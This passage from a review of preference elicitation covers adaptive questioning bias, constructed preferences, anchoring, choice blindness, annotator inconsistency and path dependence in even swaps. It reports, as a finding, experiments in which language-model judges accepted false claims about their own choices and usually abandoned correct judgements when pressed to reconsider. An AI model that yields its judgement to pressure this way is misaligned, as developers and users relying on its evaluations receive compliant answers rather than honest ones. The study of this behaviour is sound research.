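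Hauser and Toubia consider the problem modest. In their simulations, the winner's curse raised estimates by about 12% to 18%, while response errors in the real survey were about 21% of total utility. They call it "good news" that the two effects are similar in size, and expect the bias to change only decisions that are very sensitive to the estimates. This is less reassuring for a market study than for a single user, because averaging 1,000 respondents mostly cancels random errors but doesn't remove a bias that pushes every estimate upward.

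They also think the problem is easy to avoid by using polyhedral questions or asking for choices instead of numbers. They found no significant difference in bias between adaptive polyhedral choice questions and fixed ones.

### The reply from the likelihood principle

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, argue that adaptive selection can be ignored once the data are in. They rely on the *likelihood principle*, which holds that everything the data can show about a person's preferences is in the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers under each possible set of preferences. For an adaptive session, the probability of the whole record at weight w is:

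P(answer 1 | w) × Q(question 2 | answer 1) × P(answer 2 | question 2, w) × …

Q is the probability that the system asks question 2 after the first answer. The system has no access to the user's weight w and can choose questions based only on the answers, so Q is the same for every w and cancels when the system compares weights. The posterior after "A over B" and "C over B" is therefore the same whether a designer planned both questions in advance or the system chose the second based on the first answer.

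This does not contradict the table of estimates for the handle and the pocket, because the two arguments concern different averages. Hauser and Toubia fix the true values at 30 and 20, imagine repeating the session many times, and find that the average estimate is too high. Liu and colleagues take the record they have and ask which true values could have produced it.

Suppose the first answer puts the pocket 10 points ahead of the handle and the second puts the handle at 30. The first error could have been −20, 0 or +20, so the pocket is worth 60, 40 or 20, and the answers support all three values equally. If those values are equally common among people who value the handle at 30, the people who give these answers value the pocket at 40 on average. The estimate of 40 is therefore right for them as a group, even though it is 20 points too high for the respondent in the example. Knowing that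 the system chose the second question adaptively would not change the estimate.

A system that recommends an option to one user has only that user's record, so the second kind of average is the relevant one. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's stopping rule, described earlier, depends on the same argument. Someone comparing methods or reporting the average value of a handle in a market also has reason to care about the first kind.

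The reply holds only if the likelihood includes every answer that influenced the choice of a question. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, say that Hauser and Toubia found a bias because they left out the respondents' initial ratings of the features. The *Technical Appendix* confirms that in the simulation with 1,000 identical respondents, these ratings helped to choose the questions but did not enter the estimates. The omission can't be the full explanation, though, because the two-feature example uses both answers and still overestimates on average.

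Danaf and colleagues proved that the estimates are *consistent*, meaning that they approach the true values as the number of people grows. This is a weaker property than freedom from bias. They tested it by simulating 10,000 travellers who chose among monthly transport plans. The first two menus were random, and later ones showed the plans that each traveller seemed likely to want. Access to public transport was worth $100 a month on average to these travellers.

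| Menus shown so far | Estimate using every menu | Estimate without the first two menus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $96 | $191 |
| 4 | $96 | $133 |
| 8 | $98 | $104 |
| 16 | $99 | $100 |

An analysis that leaves out the first two menus treats the later ones as unrelated to the travellers' tastes, even though those tastes helped determine the later menus. The error shrinks as later answers accumulate, but faster for some quantities than for others. After 16 menus, the estimate of the travellers' general willingness to buy any plan was still off by about $8 if the first two menus were left out, but by less than $1 if they were included.

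Designers often discard these early answers. They may treat the first few questions as practice, or use a preliminary questionnaire to choose the options and then analyse only the main session. The rules for handling drift in the previous section can cause the same problem. For instance, a mistaken reset deletes answers that determined which questions came next. Practice answers should stay in the analysis, modelled with the higher error rate described earlier.

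The response model must also be right. Utility balance makes this harder because it concentrates the questions on near-ties, where the response models disagree most. Suppose a system assumes a constant error rate of 10%, and a user with a weight of 0.52 answers according to the probit model. The user has a 20% chance of choosing B over A twice in a row, and the system would then put the odds at 81 to 1 that the weight is below 0.50. The user would lose little from the wrong recommendation, but the reported confidence would be far too high. Because the record contains hardly any easy questions, the designer can't use it to check how errors depend on the utility gap. A few randomly chosen questions in every session would provide that check, as long as the system also includes their answers in the likelihood.

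The likelihood argument also assumes that the questions leave the user's preferences alone, which the next section examines.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that learn what a person wants by showing two movements and asking which is better. In one example, a robot may move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. If it chooses its question to try to eliminate half of the possibilities, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can answer reliably.

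The rule they criticize, called *volume removal*, scores a question only by how evenly the system expects the answers to split. Two identical movements split the answers perfectly, so they get the highest possible score, although the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık and colleagues instead use *information gain*:

gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weight were known

The first term is high when the system can't predict the answer, and the second is high when even a user with known preferences would hesitate. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

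Suppose the user's weight on speed is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.60. The table compares three questions under two response models from earlier, probit noise with σ = 1 and noise that grows with the size of the trade-off.

| Question | Utility gap at 0.40 | Utility gap at 0.60 | Gain, probit noise | Gain, noise grows with trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 bits | 0.15 bits |
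| A or B | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| A or C | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.39 bits | 0.15 bits |

At the average weight of 0.50, A ties with both B and D, so utility balance would pick one of those pairs rather than A against C. Under probit noise, A against C is by far the best question, because a user with a weight of 0.60 will nearly always answer it correctly. This advantage disappears if large trade-offs are harder to judge. Information gain therefore accounts for how easy a question is to answer only as well as the response model does, a limitation Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge.

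They tested the rule with 15 people who watched simulated driving and throwing tasks, and with 12 who watched a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method, in random order, without knowing which method had chosen them. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the system had learned from those questions. The samples were small. Participants also ranked the features first to encourage consistent answers, which probably made their preferences steadier than an ordinary user's.

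The method can also subtract a penalty from each question's gain, such as one for the time it takes to answer, and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. The designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. *QUIVER* applies this to different types of question, weighing the extra information from adjusting a score against the extra effort, and it can raise the penalties as the user tires. It bases the penalties on assumptions and notes that the real burden differs between people.

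More recent models differ on which questions are easy. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, a wider utility gap always makes a choice easier. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people also struggle when two options have too little in common to compare. In its model, the user prefers whichever option is closer to an ideal point, and the noise in judging an option grows with its distance from that point. The best question then compares two options a moderate distance apart, on opposite sides of the estimated ideal point, along the direction in which the estimate is least certain. The method did well on artificial data, recorded judgements of text summaries and a simulated robot. None of these tests measured whether people find distant options harder to compare.

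The amount of information in each question also matters. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) found that showing more attributes per question reduced the number of questions needed but made each one more demanding. It shows at most seven attributes, a limit taken from research on how many items people can comfortably process. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), users set limits on each objective with sliders. By the second round they reached better trade-offs than users who compared pairs, but they rated the mental effort at 3.75, compared with 2.25 for ranking all the options.

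Explaining a question may make it more useful. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tested this with 12 people teaching a robot, varying the system's prior and whether it explained its questions. Both changes improved what the robot had learned after ten questions. Participants also found answering questions less work overall than guiding the robot through the task by hand. The study found no evidence that answering took more mental effort, but with so few participants it could easily have missed a moderate increase.

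## Whether the questions create the preferences they record

A system can ignore how it chose its questions only if the questions do not change the user's preferences. Response models depend on the same assumption, because they treat an answer as a noisy report of a weight that existed before the question. Psychologists and economists have disputed this assumption for more than fifty years, mostly with experiments on gambles and prices. Two 2026 papers extend the dispute to the training of AI systems.

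### Three views of what an answer reports

Economists usually assume that people have stable preferences and report them with some error. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis point out in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012) that if stable preferences determine what people will pay for something, an irrelevant question beforehand should not change the amount. (WTP and WTA stand for willingness to pay and willingness to accept.) Defenders of the assumption need only claim that people with enough experience have fairly fixed preferences for common goods.

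Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, described earlier, also says that stable preferences exist, but that people need practice and feedback to find them.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argue that people often have no preference until they are asked for one. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic wrote that people build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, because they don't carry a complete ranking of options in their heads. A sincere, careful answer can therefore still depend on the question. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) similarly challenges the assumption that people know their own tastes. This view mainly concerns hard or unfamiliar choices, since nobody needs to construct a preference for (6, 6) over (5, 5).

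| What the designer changes | Stable preferences, reported with error | Preferences that people discover | Preferences that people construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of the questions | Answers differ only at random | Early answers may shift, later ones agree | Answers shift in a predictable direction |
| An irrelevant number or option at the start | No effect | The effect fades with practice | The effect can last, and later answers fit it |
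| The format, such as choosing or pricing | Same ranking, perhaps with more noise | The rankings converge with practice | The rankings can differ systematically |

All three views are consistent with a few answers changing when the order changes. The useful experiments therefore vary the order, format or starting number and test whether the answers shift in one direction.

### Choosing and pricing

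Lichtenstein and Slovic published a famous experiment of this kind in 1971. One gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. 173 students chose between the gambles in six pairs like this one, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. Every time they had chosen the safer gamble, 127 of the students put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing the riskier gamble but putting a higher price on the safer one was much rarer.

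Slips can produce an imbalance like this if people make more errors in one format than in the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered this possibility, but slips have a limit. Suppose half of the people truly prefer each gamble, and let r be the chance of a slip in choosing and s the chance of a slip in pricing. Among people who choose the safer gamble, the share who then price the other one higher is:

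(1 − r)s + r(1 − s)

The reversal rate can't exceed 50% if people are right at least half the time in both formats. The 127 students reversed every time, which is far above this limit.

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money and other controls, hoping to show that the effect came from poor experimental methods, but the reversals persisted.

Trade-offs between objectives can reverse in the same way. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic (1988) asked people to compare two road-safety programmes, one that would reduce casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million and one that would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67% picked the more expensive one. Other people saw the programmes with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Only 4% gave an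 amount implying that they preferred the more expensive programme at the original costs. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explain that people favour the more important objective when they choose, but weigh both when they fill in a number.

An elicitation system that mixes question formats can get conflicting answers from the same user. A user may choose B over A because safety matters more to them, which implies a weight on speed below 0.50. The same user may then say that B would need two more points of safety to match A, which implies a weight of 0.625. A system that treats both answers as noisy reports of one weight will average them, even though neither is necessarily a mistake.

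### Prices that start from a social security number

The best-known evidence that a number can shape a preference comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and two bottles of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, said whether they would buy each product for that many dollars, and then stated the most they would pay for it. A random draw could make either answer count, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

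Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The students ranked the products consistently, but the overall level of their prices depended on an irrelevant number.

Ariely and his co-authors suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine. If the first question is whether they would pay $25, they have to decide somehow, and may say yes. To be consistent, they must then value the better wine at more than $25. Their later answers agree with the first because they remember it, not because both come from an existing preference.

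Another experiment tested whether experience removes the effect. The researchers played an unpleasant 30-second sound to 132 students and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the payment they would require for sounds of different lengths, nine times in total. On average, those who started from 50 cents asked for 60 cents, those who started from 10 cents asked for 40, and those who saw no starting price asked for 44. The researchers conclude that experience with the sound did not reduce the effect, which goes against the idea that practice reveals a preference people already had.

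Fudenberg and colleagues tried to repeat the product experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, using a laboratory instead of a classroom and generating the numbers by computer. They found very weak effects or none. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, varied these and other details in three new experiments. The anchor had an effect each time, and none of the variations changed it significantly. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of anchored prices. Maniadis had also worked with Fudenberg on the failed replication.

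| Source | Participants or studies | Correlation between the starting number and the stated price |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues | 55 students, buying | 0.32 to 0.52, depending on the product |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 79 students, selling | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | 78 students, buying | close to 0 for all six products |
| Yoon and colleagues, first experiment | 116 students, buying | 0.12 to 0.41 |
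| Yoon and colleagues, second experiment | 82 students, buying | 0.13 to 0.46 |
| Li and colleagues | 53 studies | 0.27 on average |
| Li and colleagues, random numbers only | 23 studies | 0.21 on average |

The effect is probably real but smaller than the 2003 experiment suggested. With a correlation of 0.27, the starting number accounts for about 7% of the variation in prices. Results also vary much more between studies than chance would explain. Yoon and colleagues found a larger effect when the starting numbers cover the range of prices people consider reasonable, but this explains only a small part of the weak result in Los Angeles.

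Li and colleagues also found a stronger effect, with an average correlation of 0.42, when the number could seem relevant to the product's value, such as the price another buyer had paid. The first option an elicitation system shows is more like that price than like a social security number, because users can reasonably suppose the system had a reason for showing it. Some of its influence may therefore be sensible inference rather than error.

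When a user compares policies, their choices imply how much safety they would give up for a point of speed. If the first screen influences that amount, the user's later answers may all agree with it. Consistent answers in one session are therefore weak evidence that the user had this preference before the session.

### The order of thoughts

In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed *query theory*, a mechanism by which people construct preferences. In their account, people judging how much they want something ask themselves questions such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why would I not?" They answer these questions one at a time. The first brings more reasons to mind than later ones, and thinking of those reasons makes it harder to think of reasons on the other side.

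Johnson and his co-authors applied the theory to the *endowment effect*, the gap between buying and selling prices that Plott and Zeiler studied with mugs. They suggested that sellers first think of reasons to keep the object, while buyers first think of reasons not to buy it. To test this, they had people list their reasons in the order they came to mind, and scored each list:

score = 2 × (median position of reasons against − median position of reasons for) / number of reasons

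The score is 1 if a person lists every reason for having the object before any reason against it, and −1 if the order is reversed. Suppose a person lists two reasons for and then two against. The median positions are 1.5 and 3.5. The score is twice the difference between them, divided by the number of reasons, which gives 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = 1. Sellers scored 0.62 on average, and buyers scored 0.26.

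These scores alone don't show that the order of thoughts affects the price, because people might decide on a price first and then think of reasons for it. The researchers therefore controlled the order by telling some people which question to answer first. When sellers started with the reasons against having the object, the difference between buyers' and sellers' prices shrank or disappeared, which is stronger evidence that the order affects the price.

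If the theory also holds for policies, a screen that lists speed first will make users think of short journeys before near misses, and choose A more often. This extends the theory, because the endowment experiments concerned the price of one object, not a choice between two sets of scores.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*. In later studies of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

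Failing to notice a swap doesn't show that a person had no preference. They may have forgotten which face they chose or been too polite to object. A swap that changed people's later choices would be stronger evidence that the questions help create preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* cites two studies that found this. In one, people's later choices moved towards the face they wrongly believed they had chosen. In the other, reversing people's recorded political views shifted how they intended to vote.

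The paper's author, Wenbin Wu, ran three experiments. In the first, 50 participants each judged 20 pairs of AI replies. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons showed only the reply they had rejected and described it as their choice. Participants noticed only 9.0% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

Participants' written reasons show that they remembered more than the 9.0% suggests. In 34.5% of the 200 cases, the reasons fitted the reply the person had chosen. In 21%, they fitted only the substituted reply, and in 35.5% they were too vague to tell. Nine participants who never objected to a swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Only the 21% look like cases of people adopting a preference that the experiment gave them. Wu did not ask anyone to compare the replies again, so the experiment can't show whether their preferences changed.

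In the second experiment, Wu tested 15 language models of the kind that developers use in place of human raters. Each model judged 200 pairs of replies and was then calmly told that it had made the opposite choice. Nine models corrected almost all of these messages, accepting the wrong choice at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. When the models stated only a choice, without reasons, four of them accepted the wrong choice much more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. These four models seem to detect the error by rereading their own written reasons.

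Wu also correctly told the models which reply they had chosen, but said that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched in 91.4% of cases. This is compliance rather than choice blindness, because the models had an accurate record of their choice. Replacing human raters with models would therefore not remove the effect of how a question is asked. The tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are older than the best current ones, which may behave differently.

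The third experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* measured how wrong labels affect a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Wu reversed up to half of the labels in a large public dataset. Reversing 16% of the labels halved a small model's average score gap between the preferred and rejected reply, and reversing 33% did the same for a larger model. But the models' accuracy on the dataset's own test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30% reversed, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the damage.

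This is close to what an ordinary logit model predicts when a share s of labels is reversed at random. If slightly more than half of people prefer one option, the score gap between the two options is multiplied by about 1 − 2s, so it halves when about 25% of labels are reversed. If 90% prefer it, the gap halves at about 19%. In both cases the preferred option still scores higher, which is why accuracy falls so slowly.

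The damage was much greater when Wu reversed every label on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart, which almost destroyed what the models learned. Reversing the easiest 30% left most of it intact. So if the way a question is asked pushes hard choices in one direction, it could do more harm than the same number of random mistakes. But a real annotator is unlikely to get every hard pair wrong.

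Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies to the same prompt. The model trained with half of its labels reversed chose replies that were no better than random ones, according to a model trained on the original labels. The scores it gave its chosen replies still rose as it had more to choose from. The experiment shows the effect of wrong labels, but it doesn't measure how many labels are wrong in practice, because these labels were reversed deliberately.

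### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some answers don't reflect any preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often barely related. He concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers now call such answers *non-attitudes*.

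To look for non-attitudes in AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement failures and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

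The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on their judgement of whether a reply gives people anything to have a preference about. The person who gave "Hi there!" three different scores may have had no opinion, moved the slider carelessly or judged the reply against others they had just seen.

The other collection asks people to rate how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which asked for the same thing in different words. For these three, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

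Inconsistent annotators also rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistency is more than random noise. However, random answers also pull averages toward the middle of the scale. If careful annotators average 80 points and random ones 50, a group that answered randomly 44% of the time would average 13 points less. Few annotators are that careless, so random answers probably explain only part of the difference. Removing any group of annotators would also change some close majorities.

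### What a random-utility model can absorb

Defenders of response models can accept much of this evidence. *Random-utility models*, such as probit and logit, don't require a person to give the same answer every time. If someone picks A over B on 75% of screens, the model treats this as a mild preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often a reasonable way to treat constructed preferences. They object when the person has no preference for the percentage to describe, or when the answers depend on features that the model should not learn, such as the order on the screen.

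Suppose a user picks A over B 95% of the time when speed is listed first on the screen and 55% when safety is. Under the probit model with σ = 1, these figures imply weights on speed of 0.77 and 0.52. A system that always lists speed first would estimate 0.77 and could not detect the effect of the order from its data. If the system randomizes the order, the user picks A 75% of the time overall, which implies a weight of 0.61.

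The designer can also add a term for screen order to the model. This term adds or subtracts 0.76 points of utility, and the estimated weight is 0.65. The model then predicts the answers well on both screens, so a defender can fairly say that the order effect is no longer an unexplained error.

But this estimate assumes that the true weight is halfway between the weights from the two layouts, and the answers give no evidence for that. If only the safety-first screens distort the user's choices, the true weight is 0.77. Someone who thinks the questions construct the preferences would say that there is no true weight and that the model only describes how the user responds to screens. More data on the same two layouts won't settle this, because all of these accounts predict the same answers.

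The disagreement affects the recommendation only when the layout's effect is large enough to change which option is best. In this example it does not, because A is the best policy at every weight between 0.52 and 0.77.

The evidence on prices also gives defenders some support, because the students ranked the products consistently even when the starting number affected how much they would pay. A system that asks only for rankings may therefore avoid part of the problem. It can't avoid all of it, because the choice between A and B depends on how the user trades speed against safety, whereas the students agreed about products that were clearly better than others.

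### When each answer decides what comes next

In an adaptive session, an answer also determines which options the user sees next. If answering changes the preference a little, a small influence at the start could lead the user to a different part of the range. The following model illustrates how, using assumed numbers.

The five policies are A = (9, 3), D = (8, 4), B = (6, 6), E = (5, 7) and C = (3, 8). The user always picks the policy with the higher weighted sum, and the choice then pulls their weight on speed a tenth of the way towards a target:

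new weight = 0.9 × old weight + 0.1 × target

The target is the middle of the range of weights at which the chosen policy is best. It is 0.75 for A, 0.42 for E, 0.17 for C, and 0.50 for B and D, which are best only at that weight. The chosen policy stays on the screen, and the system adds the closest policy that the user hasn't seen.

The user starts with a weight of 0.48. Their best policy is E, worth 6.04, while A is worth 5.88.

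| Question | Session that starts with A and C | Weight afterwards | Session that starts with B and C | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over C | 0.507 | B over C | 0.482 |
| 2 | A over D | 0.531 | E over B | 0.475 |
| 3 | A over B | 0.553 | E over D | 0.470 |

The same person ends up with A in one session and E in the other. When E appears in the first session, at question 4, the user prefers A by 0.43 points. When A appears in the second session, they prefer E by 0.24 points. A user whose weight stayed at 0.48 would end up with E from either start.

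Neither session contains a contradiction, and repeating the questions at the end would produce no reversals. The first record looks like one from someone whose weight was always above 0.50. The user who gets A has lost 0.16 points if we judge by the starting weight, but both users have the policy they like best if we judge by the weights they finish with. If people construct their preferences, it isn't clear why the starting weight should be the one that counts.

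The loop affects few users in this model. The two starts lead to different policies only for people whose weight begins between 0.472 and 0.50, about 3% of users if weights are spread evenly. Raising the pull from a tenth to a fifth increases this to 4.5%. The effect on these users is unusually large because A, D, B and E lie on a straight line, so a small shift past 0.50 moves the best policy from one end of the line to the other. If the options formed a curve that bulged outwards, the same shift would usually lead to a similar option.

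The evidence for each step in the loop comes from different places:

| Step | Evidence from interactive optimization | Evidence from other settings |
|---|---|---|
| The starting option influences the final choice | One experiment, with a weak measure | Experiments on prices and on values for apartments |
| Each answer affects what the user sees next | True of adaptive methods by design | True of adaptive market surveys by design |
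| Answering changes what the user wants | Inferred only | Later choices of faces, voting intentions |
| The changes add up over a session | Inferred only | Not established |

Buchanan and Corner's experiment on interactive optimization, discussed in the section on first options, didn't test whether people's underlying preferences had changed. In the retirement study by Benjamin and colleagues, some students said that the questions had changed what they wanted, but this was their own account of choices they had just made inconsistently.

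The last step is the least certain. Ariely and colleagues describe a first decision that fixes the level and later answers that stay consistent with it, so later questions should move the preference little. The model gives the same result if only the first answer changes the weight, because choosing A over C already takes the weight to 0.507, past the threshold. The loop can therefore occur without a steady drift during the session, as long as the first answer changes the weight and the system bases its next questions on that answer.

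The winner's curse can make an estimate rise during a real session even if the user's preferences never change, so a rising estimate is not evidence of a loop in which the questions create the preferences they record.

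## Checking a result by reaching it along a second route

The user in the last example chose A in one session and E in another, and neither record contained a contradiction, so a designer with only one of the records could not detect the problem. To test a result before acting on it, the designer has to repeat the elicitation from another starting option or with the questions in another order.

An analysis is *path dependent* when its outcome depends on the steps that led to it (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016, *Path Dependence in Operational Research*). Lahtinen (2018) points out in *Lectio Praecursoria* that people already guard against this in everyday reasoning by sleeping on a problem, asking an outsider, or checking whether they reach the same answer from a different starting point.

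### Why held-out answers are not enough

Predicting held-out answers can show that a formula has fitted noise. But those answers come from the same session as the rest, so they share its start, order and layout.

The earlier user picks A over B on 95% of speed-first screens and 55% of safety-first ones. If every screen in the session lists speed first, a system that predicts A is right on 95% of the held-out answers about this pair, though it would be right on only 55% of safety-first screens. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure, since reward models trained on partly swapped labels lost little of it.

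A different kind of question can expose faults that held-out answers share. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe managers who score each project's value as a fraction of the most valuable project's. The analyst then ranks the projects by score divided by cost. The ranking tends to put small projects first, and the managers often reject it because it seems to favour those projects too much. Morton and Fasolo suspect that the scores don't rise enough with the size of a project. Held-out scores would have the same fault, so they would fit the model well. The managers noticed the problem only because they compared the ranking with their overall judgement.

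### Even swaps and the order of the trade-offs

In the *even swaps* method, developed by John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, the user changes an option's score on one objective and says what change on a second objective would make the new version exactly as good as the old one. When all the options have the same score on an objective, the user can ignore that objective. Any option that is no longer Pareto-optimal after a swap drops out. The swaps continue until one option is left.

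A simple version of the method uses one option as the reference and one objective as the *measuring stick*. The user adjusts every other option until it matches the reference on every objective except the measuring stick, and the option that then does best on the measuring stick wins. In Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa's example of choosing an office, the reference is an office called Lombard and the measuring stick is access to clients.

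Two biases make the order of the swaps and the choice of measuring stick matter, which they would not if people made every swap accurately. People give extra weight to the objective in which they state their answer (*measuring stick bias*, also called scale compatibility) and to whatever the option loses in the swap (loss aversion).

Suppose A = (9, 3), B = (6, 6) and a user's true weight on speed is 0.55, so A is worth 6.3 and B is worth 6. The user multiplies the weight of the measuring stick by 1.5 and the weight of a loss by 1.2. The table compares two ways of adjusting A so that it matches B on one objective.

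| | Safety as measuring stick | Speed as measuring stick |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A's speed falls from 9 to 6. How much safety must it gain? | A's safety rises from 3 to 6. How much speed can it lose? |
| Accurate answer | 3.67, so A becomes (6, 6.67) | 2.45, so A becomes (6.55, 6) |
| Biased answer | 2.93, so A becomes (6, 5.93) | 1.36, so A becomes (7.64, 6) |
| Result of the biased swap | B wins | A wins |

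A loses speed in both swaps, so loss aversion favours speed both times. The measuring stick bias works against speed in the first swap and for it in the second. The user has the same preferences and biases on both routes and makes no random errors.

In *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) tested people and found that different paths systematically led to different choices. They attribute this to two biases that accumulate over successive swaps, and they estimated the size of each.

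Small biases can add up and reverse a decision. Suppose five objectives count equally, and one policy is a point better than its rival on four of them but 3.5 points worse on the fifth, which is the measuring stick. The policy is better by half a point overall. With the biases in the table, the user asks for only 0.8 points on the measuring stick for each point given up elsewhere. The four swaps then add 3.2 points instead of 4, so the better policy appears 0.3 points worse. Random errors would partly cancel over the four swaps, but these errors are all in the same direction.

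Mustajoki and Hämäläinen (2005), in *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier*, use software to model the user's preferences during the swaps and find options that are practically dominated. This reduces the number of questions, but the model can't serve as a second route because it relies on the same swaps.

### Making the biases offset each other

A bias can push the result in opposite directions at different steps. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen illustrate this with three objectives, here called safety, speed and comfort, that truly count equally. The user's measuring stick bias doubles the weight of one objective in each comparison. The user says that safety counts twice as much as speed, and speed twice as much as comfort. Multiplying these ratios gives weights of 4 : 2 : 1.

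The analyst adds a third question, with comfort as the measuring stick, and the user says that comfort counts twice as much as safety. The three ratios form a loop. Their product would be 1 if they were consistent, but it is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Dividing each ratio by the cube root of 8, which is 2, spreads the discrepancy evenly. Every ratio becomes 1, so the weights are 1 : 1 : 1, which is correct.

The extra question can change the recommendation. With the comfort scores used earlier (7 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C), weights of 4 : 2 : 1 make C the best policy, at 6.3 against 5.3 for A. With equal weights, A is best, at 6.3 against 5.7 for C.

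This case also shows the limits of a consistency check. The three answers form a cycle, and Saaty's consistency ratio for them is 0.43, far above his limit of 0.10. The first two answers cannot contradict each other, so they pass the check but give the wrong weights. An analyst who asked the user to repair the cycle might lose the information that corrects the bias. The correction is exact only if the bias is equally strong in all three answers. If the bias multiplied the ratios by 2, 2 and 1.2, the result would be about 1.4 : 1.2 : 1, still much closer to the truth than the 4 : 2 : 1 implied by the first two answers.

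*On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases* (Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, 2020) proposes four techniques based on this idea. None of them involves asking users to change how they think or adjusting their answers numerically.

- A *virtual reference* is an invented option between the real ones. Suppose the user with a weight of 0.55 has only the loss aversion from the table. Measured in safety, A's true lead over B is 0.67 points. It comes out as 1.40 if B is the reference, 0.06 if A is, and 0.73 if the reference is a policy with a speed of 7.5.
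- An *auxiliary measuring stick* is an objective on which all the options score the same, such as an equal commute from every apartment. Extra weight on it then favours no option.
- Rotating the reference point works as described in the section on first options.
- An intermediate restart means beginning the elicitation again once the weakest options are gone, which discards the bias from earlier steps.

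Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin simulated these techniques in *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*. The simulated users gave the measuring stick 1.1, 1.3 or 1.5 times its proper weight and gave losses 1, 1.2 or 1.4 times their proper weight. Half of the settings also included random errors. The problems had 3, 5 or 8 objectives and 2, 5 or 8 options, with 5,000 random sets of options in each case. The table shows how often each method chose the same option as an unbiased process.

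| Method | Same choice as without bias |
|---|---|
| Fixed real reference | 86% |
| Virtual reference | 92% |
| Virtual reference and auxiliary measuring stick | 94% |
| Pairs of options, auxiliary measuring stick, rotating reference, restarts | 93% |
| Pairs of options, auxiliary measuring stick, virtual reference, restarts | 98% |

The last method always found the right option when there were no random errors, but needed about twice as many swaps as the others. The advantage of all four new methods over the fixed reference grew with the number of objectives.

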